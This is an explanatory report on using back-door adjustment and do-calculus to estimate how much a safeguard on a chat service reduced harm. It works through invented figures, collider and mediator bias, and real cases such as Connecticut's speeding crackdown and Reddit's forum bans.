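# Using back-door adjustment and do-calculus to measure the effect of one AI safeguard after deployment

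## What does it mean to say that a safeguard caused a fall in harm?

Back-door adjustment and do-calculus are methods for using records of what happened to work out what an intervention would do. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed both in the 1990s for situations where an experiment is impractical. Companies that run AI chat services are often in that situation when they add safeguards to a model they have already released. A safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from the model, such as a filter on its answers or a rule that sends delicate conversations to a more careful model. To find out whether a safeguard worked, the company often has only the logs of ordinary use.

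Suppose an invented chat service switches on a new safeguard. Its detector flagged 12 in every 10,000 conversations as harmful in the month before, and 7.65 in the month after. These numbers are fictional throughout the report, but real companies publish figures of the same form. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, reported falls of 65 to 80 per cent in answers that missed the company's standards.

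The measured harm rate of the invented service fell from 12 to 7.65 per 10,000, a drop of a little over a third. To say that the safeguard caused the fall is to compare the second month's rate with the rate that month would have had with the safeguard off, which can't be observed because the safeguard was on. If the rate would have stayed at 12, the safeguard reduced it by 4.35. If it would have fallen to 7.65 anyway, the safeguard had no effect. If it would have risen to 15, the safeguard prevented more harm than the drop suggests. The two logged figures are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

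Medicine defines a drug's effect in the same way. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of an international guideline, defines a treatment effect as the difference between how patients fared on a treatment and how the same patients would have fared without it or on a different one.

A before-and-after comparison uses the month before a safeguard was added to estimate what the later month would have been like without it. The estimate is sound only if nothing else that affects harm changed in between. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) examines a famous case, Connecticut's crackdown on speeding after a record year for road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the policy with saving 40 lives. But 1956 might have been a dry year, or more drivers might have started wearing seat belts. Deaths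 fell in comparable states too. Governors also tend to crack down after terrible years, which tend to be followed by milder ones regardless of policy, because an extreme figure is partly luck. Campbell did conclude that the crackdown had some effect, chiefly because Connecticut's death rate kept falling faster than that of four comparable states in the following years. The one-year drop the governor cited could not have shown this. A company that adds a safeguard in response to an alarming month is in much the same position.

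### What else could have lowered the rate

The most obvious alternative explanation for a fall in harm is a change in the traffic mix, meaning who uses the service and for what, as shares of all conversations. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations on its consumer service between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. It attributed the shift partly to winter breaks and partly to an influx of more casual users. The mix also changes within a week. In its June report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at about 35 per cent on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people turn more to emotional support and medical questions. If those conversations carry more risk than ones about spreadsheets, a month with five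 weekends will have a higher harm rate than a month with four, even if the product doesn't change. The user base changes too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that growth in the first quarter spread across age groups and deepened in more countries.

Users' behaviour can change even when the mix of users stays the same. For example, someone whose request the model has refused twice words it differently the third time and remembers the wording. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 3 percentage points more often than newer users working on the same narrowly defined tasks. The earlier users may have learned from experience, but Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be different kinds of people, or that those who got poor results may have left. Learning would be a change in behaviour,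 whereas a change in the proportion of early adopters would be a change in the mix.

The model may also change. If the service moves to a new version in the week the safeguard goes live, harm may fall because the new version answers better. Other changes usually coincide with a release too. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a Google paper about usage rather than harm, describes marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal shifts in demand. Any before-and-after difference includes the effects of all these changes as well as any effect of the safeguard.

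Finally, the measured rate is based on a count of flags, so a new detector can lower it without any fall in harm. In Campbell's example, a change in measurement raised the count instead. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also changed how crimes were recorded, while recorded homicides barely changed. The problem is worse for AI services because the events are so rare. OpenAI warns that even small differences in measurement can significantly shift its figures for mental-health emergencies, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

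### The causal graph

To work out which other possible causes an analyst must account for, and how, Pearl uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) brings together a graphical test for when adjusting for recorded variables gives the causal effect and three rules, called the do-calculus, for cases the test does not cover. Pearl left open whether the three rules were enough to derive every effect that can be derived at all. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) shows that they are.

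Write S for the safeguard (on or off), U for the traffic mix, B for user behaviour and M for the model version, including its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. H is whether a conversation was really harmful, and Y is whether the detector flagged it. The graph for the invented service then has these arrows:

- calendar time → S, M, U, B and the detector
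- S, M, U and B → H
- H and the detector → Y

Calendar time stands for everything that changes with the date, such as school terms, news stories and the company's release schedule, so it is not a cause in the way a filter is.

Most of the assumptions in such a graph come from the arrows it omits. This one has no arrow from S to U, which assumes that the safeguard neither drives anyone away nor attracts anyone. It also has no arrow from S to the detector, which would be wrong for a service whose new filter also supplies the flags. If the company launched the safeguard because of a bad month, the graph also needs an arrow from earlier harm to S.

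A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Some paths carry association and others don't, depending on how the arrows meet at each variable along the path. In the chain S → H → Y, the safeguard changes harm and harm changes flags, so S and Y vary together. In the fork S ← calendar time → U, the date affects both the safeguard and the traffic mix, so they vary together although neither causes the other. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means comparing only conversations in which it has the same value, blocks the association in both structures. Among conversations from the same day, for instance, the date is constant, so it can't make the safeguard and the traffic mix vary together.

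A collider behaves the opposite way. It is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, like Y in H → Y ← detector, and it blocks the path until somebody conditions on it. Suppose the service runs two detector settings side by side on the same day, each on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations of which 10 are harmful. The strict setting flags all 10 harmful conversations and 30 harmless ones. The lenient setting flags 8 harmful conversations and 2 harmless ones. Across all conversations, setting and harm are unrelated. Among flagged conversations, however, a quarter are harmful under the strict setting and four fifths under the lenient one, so looking only at flags creates an association between setting and harm. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as whether a human reviewer opened the file, creates a weaker association of the same kind.

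The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are statistically independent when Z is held fixed.

In the graph of the invented service, the safeguard affects the flags along the causal path S → H → Y. Some other paths also leave S through H, such as S → H ← U ← calendar time → detector → Y, but they are closed because H is a collider on them. Four more paths between S and Y are back-door paths, Pearl's term for paths that begin with an arrow into S. Three run from S back to calendar time and then through U, B or M to H and on to Y. The fourth runs from S back to calendar time and then through the detector to Y. All four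 are open, so the raw fall from 12 to 7.65 mixes the safeguard's effect with the association these paths carry. Calendar time is a confounder here, a common cause of the safeguard's being on and of harm. A larger log would not remove the bias. In Pearl's opening example, farmers decide for themselves which plots to fumigate, partly according to last year's pests, and the resulting bias persists whatever the sample size.

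When the outcome is real harm (H) rather than flags (Y), the path through the detector is S ← calendar time → detector → Y ← H. This path is closed because Y is a collider. If a company sends only flagged conversations to human reviewers to learn how many were really harmful, it conditions on Y and opens the path.

Data can partly check a graph like this by testing the independences it implies. This graph links traffic mix and model version only through the date and through their common effects, so the two should be unrelated on any one day. They were related on Claude, where paying users in the February week that Anthropic sampled chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks but 45 per cent of educational ones. Wherever users pick their own model, the graph needs an arrow from U to M. We assume that the company picks the model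 in the invented service.

Other assumptions can't be checked against the records in this way. An association between the safeguard and the traffic mix can look the same whether a change of users prompted the safeguard or the safeguard put users off. Pearl calls this the basic limitation of the method, because the results rest on causal assumptions which "cannot usually be tested in observational studies". In a comment printed with the paper, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that doubt about unobserved common causes makes epidemiologists rightly cautious about calling a risk factor a cause. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion from non-experimental data needs assumptions of this kind, and that a graph at least lets others see and dispute them. This is a fair defence of drawing a graph, though it gives no reason to believe any particular graph.

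### Observing a safeguard and switching it on

The expression P(H | S=1) means the probability that a conversation is harmful, given that the safeguard was on. Anyone with the log, and a reliable way to judge harm, can compute it. P(H | do(S=1)) is the probability of harm if the company were to switch the safeguard on by intervention, whatever would otherwise have decided the matter. Pearl introduced the distinction because ordinary probability notation has no way to express it. (The 1995 paper writes "set" where later work writes "do".)

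The definition is mechanical. In a causal graph each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance, so the probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(time) · P(S | time) · P(M | time) · P(U | time) · P(B | time) · P(detector | time) · P(H | S, M, U, B) · P(Y | H, detector)

The intervention do(S=1) removes the factor P(S | time), which describes how the safeguard normally comes to be on, and sets S=1 in the factor for H. The other factors stay the same. In the diagram, this removes the arrow into S and keeps all the others. Observing that S=1 removes no arrows, so the observation is evidence about the date, and therefore about the users, model and detector.

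An invented example shows how much the observed difference in harm can differ from the causal one. A company runs a rerouting rule only at weekends, and the rule has no effect on harm. The harm rate is 6 per 10,000 conversations on weekdays and 10 per 10,000 at weekends, with equal traffic every day. Then P(H | S=1) is 10 per 10,000 and P(H | S=0) is 6, so the rule appears to increase harm. Under do(S=1), the rule runs all week and the rate is the weekly average, (5 × 6 + 2 × 10) / 7, or about 7.1 per 10,000. The rate is the same under do(S=0), so the causal difference is zero.

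### Which effect?

Even with the right notation, "the effect of the safeguard" still needs a precise definition. The FDA's non-binding guideline recommends specifying in advance the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable to measure for each patient, and the summary used to compare those measurements. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (2025) lists a fifth component, which is how to handle events that occur after treatment starts and change what the outcome means, such as a patient stopping the drug. On a chat service, the closest equivalent is a user who is refused and takes the same request to a competitor. Whether that counts as harm prevented depends on whose harm the company set out to measure.

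The alternative needs particular care because a new filter often replaces an old one. The new filter may look excellent compared with no filter but add almost nothing compared with the old one. Population and period matter because the same filter can help teenagers a lot and programmers only a little, or work well for a month until people learn how to evade it.

Rates and counts can also move in opposite directions. If the invented service had grown from 10 million conversations in the first month to 20 million in the second, its flags would have risen from 12,000 to 15,300 while the rate fell by more than a third. A company judging its product would look at the rate, but a public-health official might care more about the count and would then have to ask whether the safeguard contributed to the growth in conversations.

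For the invented service, the population is all conversations in the second month, the outcome is the harm rate, and the alternative is no safeguard. The effect is P(H | do(S=0)) − P(H | do(S=1)) for that month. The safeguard was on, so if the detector's flags are accurate, the second term is the recorded rate of 7.65 per 10,000. The first term is the harm rate that the same month would have had with the same users and model but the safeguard off.

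## How does back-door adjustment separate a safeguard from a change in users?

The missing rate has to come from conversations without the safeguard, and in this log those all took place in the first month, when the mix of users was different. Back-door adjustment corrects for this difference by comparing conversations of the same kind. The analyst calculates each kind's harm rate with and without the safeguard, then averages the two sets of rates using the same proportions of each kind for both.

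The variables that define the kinds make up the adjustment set, Z. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test of whether a given Z will do. It has two conditions:

- Z contains no descendant of the safeguard, meaning nothing that the safeguard affects, directly or through other variables.
- Z blocks every back-door path from the safeguard to harm.

If Z meets both, and every kind of conversation occurs both with and without the safeguard, the harm rate under intervention is

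P(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_z P(H | S=s, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

where Σ_z means adding up over every value z that Z can take. Everything on the right-hand side can come from a log.

To see why this works, start in the imagined world where the company has set the safeguard to s. The overall harm rate there, as in any population, is the average of the rates for each kind of conversation, weighted by how common each kind is:

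P(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_z P(H | do(S=s), Z=z) · P(Z=z | do(S=s))

The safeguard affects nothing in Z, so setting it doesn't change the proportions of each kind of conversation, and P(Z=z | do(S=s)) becomes P(Z=z). Within one kind of conversation, Z is fixed, which blocks every back-door path. Any non-causal path that leaves S by an outgoing arrow must run into a collider downstream of S, and it stays closed because Z contains nothing downstream of S. The only association left between safeguard and harm is therefore causal. The probability of harm is the same whether we observe S=s or set it, so P(H | do(S=s), Z=z) becomes P(H | S=s, Z=z).

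The raw rate has almost the same formula:

P(H | S=s) = Σ_z P(H | S=s, Z=z) · P(Z=z | S=s)

The adjusted and raw comparisons differ only in the last factor. The raw comparison weights each month's results by that month's own mix of users, so a change in the mix is counted as an effect of the safeguard.

Statisticians used this adjustment long before Pearl. They justified it by assuming that, within each kind of case, the outcomes a case would have with and without treatment are unrelated to whether it received treatment. That assumption is hard to judge directly, and Pearl's criterion replaces it with a check on a graph. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the formula from the older assumption in three lines, the last of which also requires consistency. Here, consistency means that "safeguard on" must refer to the same safeguard in the log as in the question. If the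 company tightened its filter halfway through the month, the log records two different safeguards as "safeguard on".

### The fall from 12 to 7.65

The graph of the invented service has four open back-door paths, which run through the traffic mix, user behaviour, the model version and the detector. Suppose for now that the company kept the same model and detector in both months, and that each kind of user behaved as before. Then only the traffic mix path is open, and Z needs to include only the kind of conversation. The company sorts conversations into work and companionship, where people talk to the model for company or emotional support. Harm rates are per 10,000 conversations.

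| | Share before | Harm rate before | Share after | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 20% | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| Work | 80% | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| All conversations | 100% | 12 | 100% | 7.65 |

Harm fell by 10 per cent within each kind of user but by 36 per cent overall, because the riskier kind's share of users halved. Applying the later rates to the earlier mix of users gives 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 10.8. The safeguard therefore lowered the rate by 10 per cent, from 12 to 10.8, and the change in users accounts for the remaining drop from 10.8 to 7.65.

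It is equally legitimate to weight the earlier rates by the later mix. This gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 per 10,000, compared with the 7.65 that the company recorded. The fall is again 10 per cent, but it is now 0.85 per 10,000 instead of 1.2. The change in users accounts for 3.5 of the total drop of 4.35, instead of 3.15.

The absolute split changes with the mix of conversations because the safeguard prevents 4 harms per 10,000 companionship conversations but only 0.5 per 10,000 work conversations. The share of companionship conversations fell by 10 percentage points, so the safeguard prevents 0.35 fewer harms per 10,000 conversations in the later mix (10 per cent of the 3.5 difference), which accounts for the drop from 1.2 to 0.85. The percentage reduction is the same in both mixes only because the safeguard cut harm by the same proportion in both kinds of conversation. If it had reduced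 harm only in companionship conversations, it would have cut total harm by 6.7 per cent in the earlier mix and 4.7 per cent in the later one.

So P(Z=z) in the formula has to be the mix in the population the question is about. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) treats the average effects over the whole population, the treated and the untreated as different quantities. For the invented service, with equal traffic in both months, they are about 1.03, 0.85 and 1.2 per 10,000. The question for this service was about the second month, so the missing rate is 8.5 and the effect is 0.85. A company could honestly publish any of the three, so readers have good reason to ask which mix it used.

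### Choosing what to adjust for

Z can leave out a cause of harm that has nothing to do with when the safeguard was on, because that cause lies on no back-door path. A user's bad night's sleep, for example, may affect how a conversation goes, but it can stay out of Z if it is unrelated to the safeguard's timing. Z can also include variables that aren't common causes themselves. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows graphs in which an unrecorded common cause acts through a recorded variable, and adjusting for the recorded variable is enough. The traffic mix is a recorded variable of this kind. Exams, a news story or an advertising campaign may have changed it, and the company doesn't need to know which, provided that the cause affects harm only by changing the kinds of conversation people have.

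Some variables make matters worse, including some that the company recorded before the safeguard existed. Suppose it rolls the safeguard out gradually, and faster in countries where newspapers have criticised the service. Bad press also prompts users to contact customer support, and so does distress. Distress makes a harmful conversation more likely, while bad press has no effect on harm. The graph then has the shape of an M, with the two unrecorded causes at the peaks and the support request in the dip between them:

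S ← bad press → support request ← distress → H

The support request is a collider, so the path through it is closed and the raw comparison is sound, but adjusting for the request opens the path. Suppose there are 2,000 users, half of them in countries with bad press, and a tenth of each half is distressed. Everyone who is distressed or lives in a country with bad press contacts support. The safeguard covers three quarters of the users in countries with bad press and one quarter of the users elsewhere. Overall, 10 per cent of users are distressed whether or not they have the safeguard. Among those who contacted support, the figure is 13 per cent with the safeguard (100 of 775) and 31 per cent without it (100 of 325), because users in countries without bad press contacted support only if they were distressed. None of the users who didn't contact support are distressed, so the average across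 those who did and those who didn't, weighted by group size, is 7 per cent with the safeguard and 17 per cent without. If harm is proportional to distress, a useless safeguard will seem to have cut harm by more than half.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Analysts have long been advised to adjust for everything recorded before treatment. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) summarises the reasoning, which is that any such variable might be a confounder, so including them all gives the best chance of leaving none out. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) partly supports that advice. For linear models, it finds that the bias from an M-shaped graph tends to be small compared with ordinary confounding, and that slight departures from a perfect M usually favour adjusting.

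Strong, non-linear relationships are the exception. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately extreme example with yes-or-no variables, in which adjustment shrinks an effect of 16 percentage points to 6. It also notes that choosing whom to study can have the same result as adjusting, as in research on very premature birth and childhood diabetes that covered only the children of non-diabetic mothers. The support-request example is extreme too, since real users don't follow such a strict rule. On this evidence, an analyst unsure whether to adjust for a variable recorded before launch should usually do so if it plausibly affects harm.

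There is less reason to adjust for a variable that affects only the safeguard. For example, an engineering team's holiday rota might influence the launch date but have no other connection with harm. Adjusting for it removes no confounding. Cinelli and colleagues warn that, in linear models, such an adjustment will amplify the existing bias if a confounder remains unrecorded.

Often several adjustment sets are valid. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2019) discusses the effect of poor education on diabetes. Family income affects both a person's education and their mother's risk of diabetes. The mother's diabetes affects the person's own risk, and her genes affect both risks. Adjusting for the mother's diabetes alone blocks the path from income through her diabetes to the person's, but it also opens a new path, because her diabetes is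 a collider between income and genes. Adjusting for income alone works, and so does adjusting for both the mother's diabetes and her genes. A researcher who had recorded neither income nor genes couldn't tell whether adjusting for the mother's diabetes would reduce the bias or increase it.

The back-door criterion never approves an invalid set, but it does reject some valid ones. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2010), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, give a complete criterion. Z is valid if it blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome, and if it contains no variable that lies on a causal path after the treatment, nor anything downstream of such a variable. This allows Z to include some consequences of the treatment. If a filter slows the model's replies, and the delay neither affects harm nor shares a cause with it, adjusting for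 the delay creates no bias. (Adjusting for consequences that do matter is another story, which comes up when a safeguard changes who uses the service.)

The extra freedom is useful when the order of events is unclear. Shpitser and colleagues consider a drug and long-term alcohol abuse. If the drinking came before the drug, it affects both the reaction to the drug and the outcome, so a researcher must adjust for it. If it came afterwards, it had no time to affect the outcome, and adjusting does no harm. A researcher who doesn't know which came first can therefore adjust for the drinking.

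The criterion is complete, meaning that if a set fails it, adjusting for that set gives the wrong answer in at least one model with the same graph. The criterion covers only adjustment, but in some graphs an effect is identifiable even though no adjustment set exists. Those cases call for do-calculus.

Checking every set by hand is impractical, since 30 candidate variables form more than a billion sets. The algorithms of van der Zander and colleagues avoid this. They delete the first arrow of each causal path from treatment to outcome, so that only non-causal paths remain, and then look for permitted variables that separate treatment from outcome in the remaining graph. The algorithms can list every valid set, and the time between one set and the next grows only moderately with the size of the graph. They can also find the smallest sets, or the sets with the lowest total weight if the user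 assigns a weight to each variable. For a chat service, the weights might reflect privacy, because recording the time of day is much less intrusive than recording the subject of a conversation. The free software package dagitty includes these algorithms.

A computer-generated list of adjustment sets is reliable only if the graph is correct. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that a set can be valid in the graph an analyst has inferred but invalid in the true one, without the analyst realising. One precaution is to block a path in two places. In an example from *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025), adjusting for either of two variables is enough if the graph is right, but adjusting for both remains valid under more kinds of missing arrow. Adding a variable can also introduce bias, as in the M-shaped graph.

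### Which valid set is most precise?

Valid sets all give the right answer with unlimited data, but with a finite log some give much noisier estimates than others. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, worked out which set is best for linear models. In a large sample of n cases, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

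(1/n) × (variance of the outcome given treatment and Z) / (variance of the treatment given Z)

Adjusting for a variable that helps predict the outcome makes the estimate more precise, but adjusting for one that helps predict the treatment makes it less precise, because fewer cases remain that are alike except for the treatment.

In one example from Henckel and colleagues, every valid adjustment set has to contain a certain confounder. They randomly drew six models that fit the graph, and in all six the best set was the confounder plus a direct cause of the outcome. Replacing that cause of the outcome with an unnecessary cause of the treatment multiplied the variance of the estimate by between 1.5 and 5.7. At the upper end, the analyst would need nearly six times as much data for the same precision. Yet analysts often adjust for the direct causes of the treatment, because these are easy to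 find and always satisfy the back-door criterion when the analyst has recorded them all.

The best set consists of the direct causes of the outcome and of any variables on the causal paths from the treatment to the outcome. It excludes the treatment, the variables on those paths and anything downstream of them. For harm in the invented service, the set is the traffic mix, user behaviour and the model version. If the outcome is flags instead, the set also includes the detector. An analyst who starts with a larger set can drop each variable that adds no information about the outcome once the treatment and the rest of the set are known, starting with calendar time. Rotnitzky and Smucler (2019), in *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation*, prove that the same set is best for a broad class of estimators, without assuming linearity.

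Two later results qualify this rule. It applies to the average effect over the whole population, whereas the question about the invented service concerns only the month with the safeguard, which makes it a question about the effect on the treated. For such effects, Okubo proves that no rule based on the graph alone can always pick the best set. In 10 of 49 randomly generated structures, the two kinds of effect had different best sets, and using the wrong one raised the variance modestly, by 3 to 26 per cent. Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025), in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*, show that in small samples even an invalid set can give estimates closer to the truth on average, if the bias from leaving out a weak confounder is smaller than the noise from including it. In a service with millions of conversations, the noise is already small, so there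 is little reason to accept that bias.

### Positivity and estimation

The adjustment formula needs a harm rate for each kind of conversation both with and without the safeguard. Positivity ensures that both rates exist by requiring 0 < P(S=1 | Z=z) < 1 for every value z that occurs in the population. Estimating the effect on the treated requires only the upper bound, P(S=1 | Z=z) < 1, which means that every kind of conversation in the second month must also be able to occur without the safeguard. The estimate doesn't use kinds of conversation that vanished after the first month.

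Companionship and work conversations took place in both months, so the worked example passes. Calendar time is a valid adjustment set in theory, because it blocks every back-door path by itself, but it would fail here because no date in the log has conversations both with and without the safeguard. Zivich and colleagues distinguish such failures, where a combination could never have occurred, from gaps due to chance, which a larger sample may fill. Researchers can't always tell the two apart from the data alone. In the paper's illustrative table, all 15 people in one group received the treatment, and only outside knowledge could show whether this was due to a rule or chance. The problem is most serious when a safeguard is launched for everyone together with a new model, and that case needs to be handled separately.

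The worked example uses standardisation. The analyst estimates a harm rate for each kind of conversation with and without the safeguard, then averages both sets of rates over the same mix of conversations. When Z has too many combinations of values for a table, a regression model can supply the rates. The analyst uses it to predict the risk of every conversation with the safeguard on and with it off, then averages the differences. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) explains that the result is generally biased if the regression misdescribes how harm depends on Z.

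Inverse-probability weighting gives each conversation a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a conversation of its kind had the safeguard setting it had. With equal traffic in both months, a third of companionship conversations had the safeguard, so each of those counts three times. It is simpler to reweight the first month to match the later month's mix. A companionship conversation from the first month then counts half (10 per cent over 20) and a work conversation 1.125 times (90 over 80), which gives 8.5 again. Probabilities close to zero produce very large weights, so a handful of conversations can determine the result. Analysts often limit the probabilities to a range such as 0.05 to 0.95, which reduces noise but introduces a bias that more data won't remove.

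Doubly robust methods combine an outcome model with weighting. A common version takes the outcome model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a rate of 12 for every conversation without the safeguard, which is 28 too low for companionship and 7 too high for work. Weighted by the later mix, these errors average 0.1 × 28 − 0.9 × 7 = −3.5, and 12 − 3.5 gives the correct rate of 8.5. If the outcome model is correct instead, its errors average zero within each kind of conversation, so the estimate is right even if the weights are wrong. The method therefore needs only one of the two models to be correct. If both are wrong, their errors multiply, and Zhang and colleagues quote a description of the method as "possibly doubly fragile". None of these methods corrects for a confounder missing from Z.

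### What a label such as "companionship" leaves out

Sorting conversations into companionship and work adjusts for changes in the mix of the two, but not for changes within each. Companionship, for example, includes both idle chat and conversations with people in crisis. Suppose that the safeguard does nothing, and that in both months crisis conversations have a harm rate of 220 per 10,000 and other companionship conversations a rate of 20. If crises made up 10 per cent of companionship conversations in the first month and 8 per cent in the second, the rate for companionship falls from 40 to 36. The same can happen in work conversations. If 6 per cent of them have a rate of 52 and the rest a rate of 2, and the risky share drops to 5 per cent, the rate for work falls from 5 to 4.5. These are the figures in the table, so the 10 per cent reduction that adjustment attributed to the safeguard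 could also come from a change in users.

The label in the graph is only a crude record of the traffic mix, so adjusting for it only partly blocks the back-door path. Finer labels block more of the path but leave fewer conversations under each label, and eventually some labels occur only with the safeguard or only without it. Merging labels fills these gaps, but Zivich and colleagues count that as a further assumption, in this case that the merged conversations are alike in the ways that matter. An analyst can at least split "companionship" further and check whether the 10 per cent figure holds.

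If the company labels each conversation using its full text, the safeguard can affect the label, because that text includes the model's replies. For example, a companionship chat that the safeguard cut short after two messages may be labelled as something else. Adjusting for a label that the safeguard affects violates the back-door criterion. Labelling each conversation by the user's first message avoids this, unless the safeguard has already changed who writes that message.

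## What if the safeguard itself changed who uses the service?

The worked example assumed that the safeguard did not contribute to the fall in companionship conversations from 20 to 10 per cent of the total. But a filter that interrupts intimate conversations gives the people who came for them a reason to leave. If that happened, the arrow from calendar time to the traffic mix should be replaced with one from the safeguard to the traffic mix, S → U. The mix is then a mediator, a variable through which the safeguard affects harm.

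With the same model, detector and user behaviour in both months, the new graph has no open back-door path, so the adjustment set can be empty. The set can't include the traffic mix, because the mix is now a descendant of the safeguard. The raw comparison therefore gives the safeguard's total effect, including the effect of users leaving. The safeguard lowered the harm rate from 12 to 7.65 per 10,000, or by 36 per cent. The 10 per cent reduction within each kind of conversation is its direct effect, the part that doesn't come from the change in traffic mix.

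### Why the log fits both graphs

An analyst can describe the log by starting from the safeguard or from the mix:

P(S) · P(U | S) · P(H | S, U) = P(U) · P(S | U) · P(H | S, U)

With equal traffic in both months, half of all conversations had the safeguard and a tenth of those were about companionship, which makes 5 per cent of the total. Starting from the mix of conversations gives the same figure, because 15 per cent of all conversations were about companionship and a third of those had the safeguard. The two products are equal for every combination of values, so no statistical test on these three variables can distinguish the two graphs, however many conversations are logged. Adding the date doesn't help, because the safeguard was off throughout the first month and on throughout the second.

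Evidence from outside these columns can help. If companionship users started leaving two weeks before the launch, the safeguard didn't start the decline. If most of them closed their accounts within an hour of a refusal, it probably contributed.

The safeguard may also have caused only part of the decline in companionship conversations. Let x be the share of second-month conversations that would have been about companionship without the safeguard. The harm rate without it would then have been 40x + 5(1 − x). Shares of 10 and 20 per cent give the two reductions calculated earlier, 10 and 36 per cent. If half of the decline would have happened anyway, x is 15 per cent, the rate is 10.25 and the reduction is 25 per cent. The log doesn't contain enough information to narrow this range, which assumes that without the safeguard the companionship share would neither have grown nor have fallen below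 10 per cent.

A company that cares only about the harm rate of its own service needs the total effect to decide whether to keep the safeguard. The direct effect is more useful to a company considering the same filter for an office assistant that its users can't abandon. It also matters to engineers choosing between two filters, since a filter can have a large total effect because it irritates vulnerable people so much that they leave the service. A public-health official needs to know what happened to the people who left, which neither effect measures.

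### Adjusting for something that happened after launch

If the safeguard drove users away, an analyst who adjusts for the traffic mix and reports the result as the whole effect misses the part due to their leaving, which is 3.15 of the 4.35 per 10,000. The 10 per cent may also be wrong as an estimate of the direct effect, because a factor such as distress can affect both whether someone stays and whether their conversations are harmful. The mix is then a collider on the path S → U ← distress → H, and comparing companionship conversations only with each other opens that path.

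Suppose 900 people use the service equally often for companionship. Half are distressed and have a harm rate of 60 per 10,000 conversations. The other half have a rate of 20, so the average is 40. A filter that prevents no harm annoys everyone, but it annoys distressed people more. It drives away 290 of the 450 distressed users and 210 of the rest. The 400 who remain have an average rate of 36. The harm rate in companionship conversations has fallen by 10 per cent, as in the original table, although no conversation has become safer.

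In this example, the analyst could discover the mistake by checking the first-month rate for the same 400 people, which was also 36. But following the same people doesn't always work. Someone may stay because they are recovering and no longer run into the filter, and their harm rate would have fallen anyway.

Sometimes people stay on the service but their recorded details change. Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, notes that weak enforcement makes it easy to sign up with a false age. A 15-year-old who returns as a 25-year-old reduces the recorded share of minors and lowers the actual average age of those recorded as adults. An analysis that adjusts for recorded age would then compare "adults" before the change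 with a different mix of people recorded as adults after it.

Bans create the same problem in a stronger form. If a company bans the accounts with the most flags and then measures the rate of harm among the remaining users, that rate will fall even if nobody's behaviour changes. The fall is a real benefit to the service, but it isn't evidence that the ban deterred anyone.

The best-known study of remaining users concerns Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 members of the first and 3,347 of the second. It matched each member with a user of similar forums who had a comparable account age, number of posts and score from other users. It then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among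 these controls from the change among the members.

After the closures, 21 per cent of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10 per cent of their controls. For r/CoonTown the figures were 19 and 16 per cent, and its members were also more likely than their controls to delete their accounts (21 per cent against 13). Among those who stayed, the use of hateful words fell relative to the controls by 91 per cent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 per cent for r/CoonTown, based on a list of words that the researchers checked by hand. With a longer, automatically generated list, the falls were 82 and 59 per cent.

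In a footnote, Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the members who stayed would also have stayed if their forum had remained open, and the controls who stayed would also have stayed if theirs had closed. If the closures drove away the most hateful members, their departure caused part of the fall, though probably not the largest part. Even counting inactive and deleted accounts separately, the closures removed at most about 12 extra users in every 100, and those users would have to have written most of the hateful language to explain falls of this size. Still, the members had used this language mostly in the two closed forums, so much of the fall may reflect the loss of a place to use it, which makes the fall weak evidence that they changed their minds.

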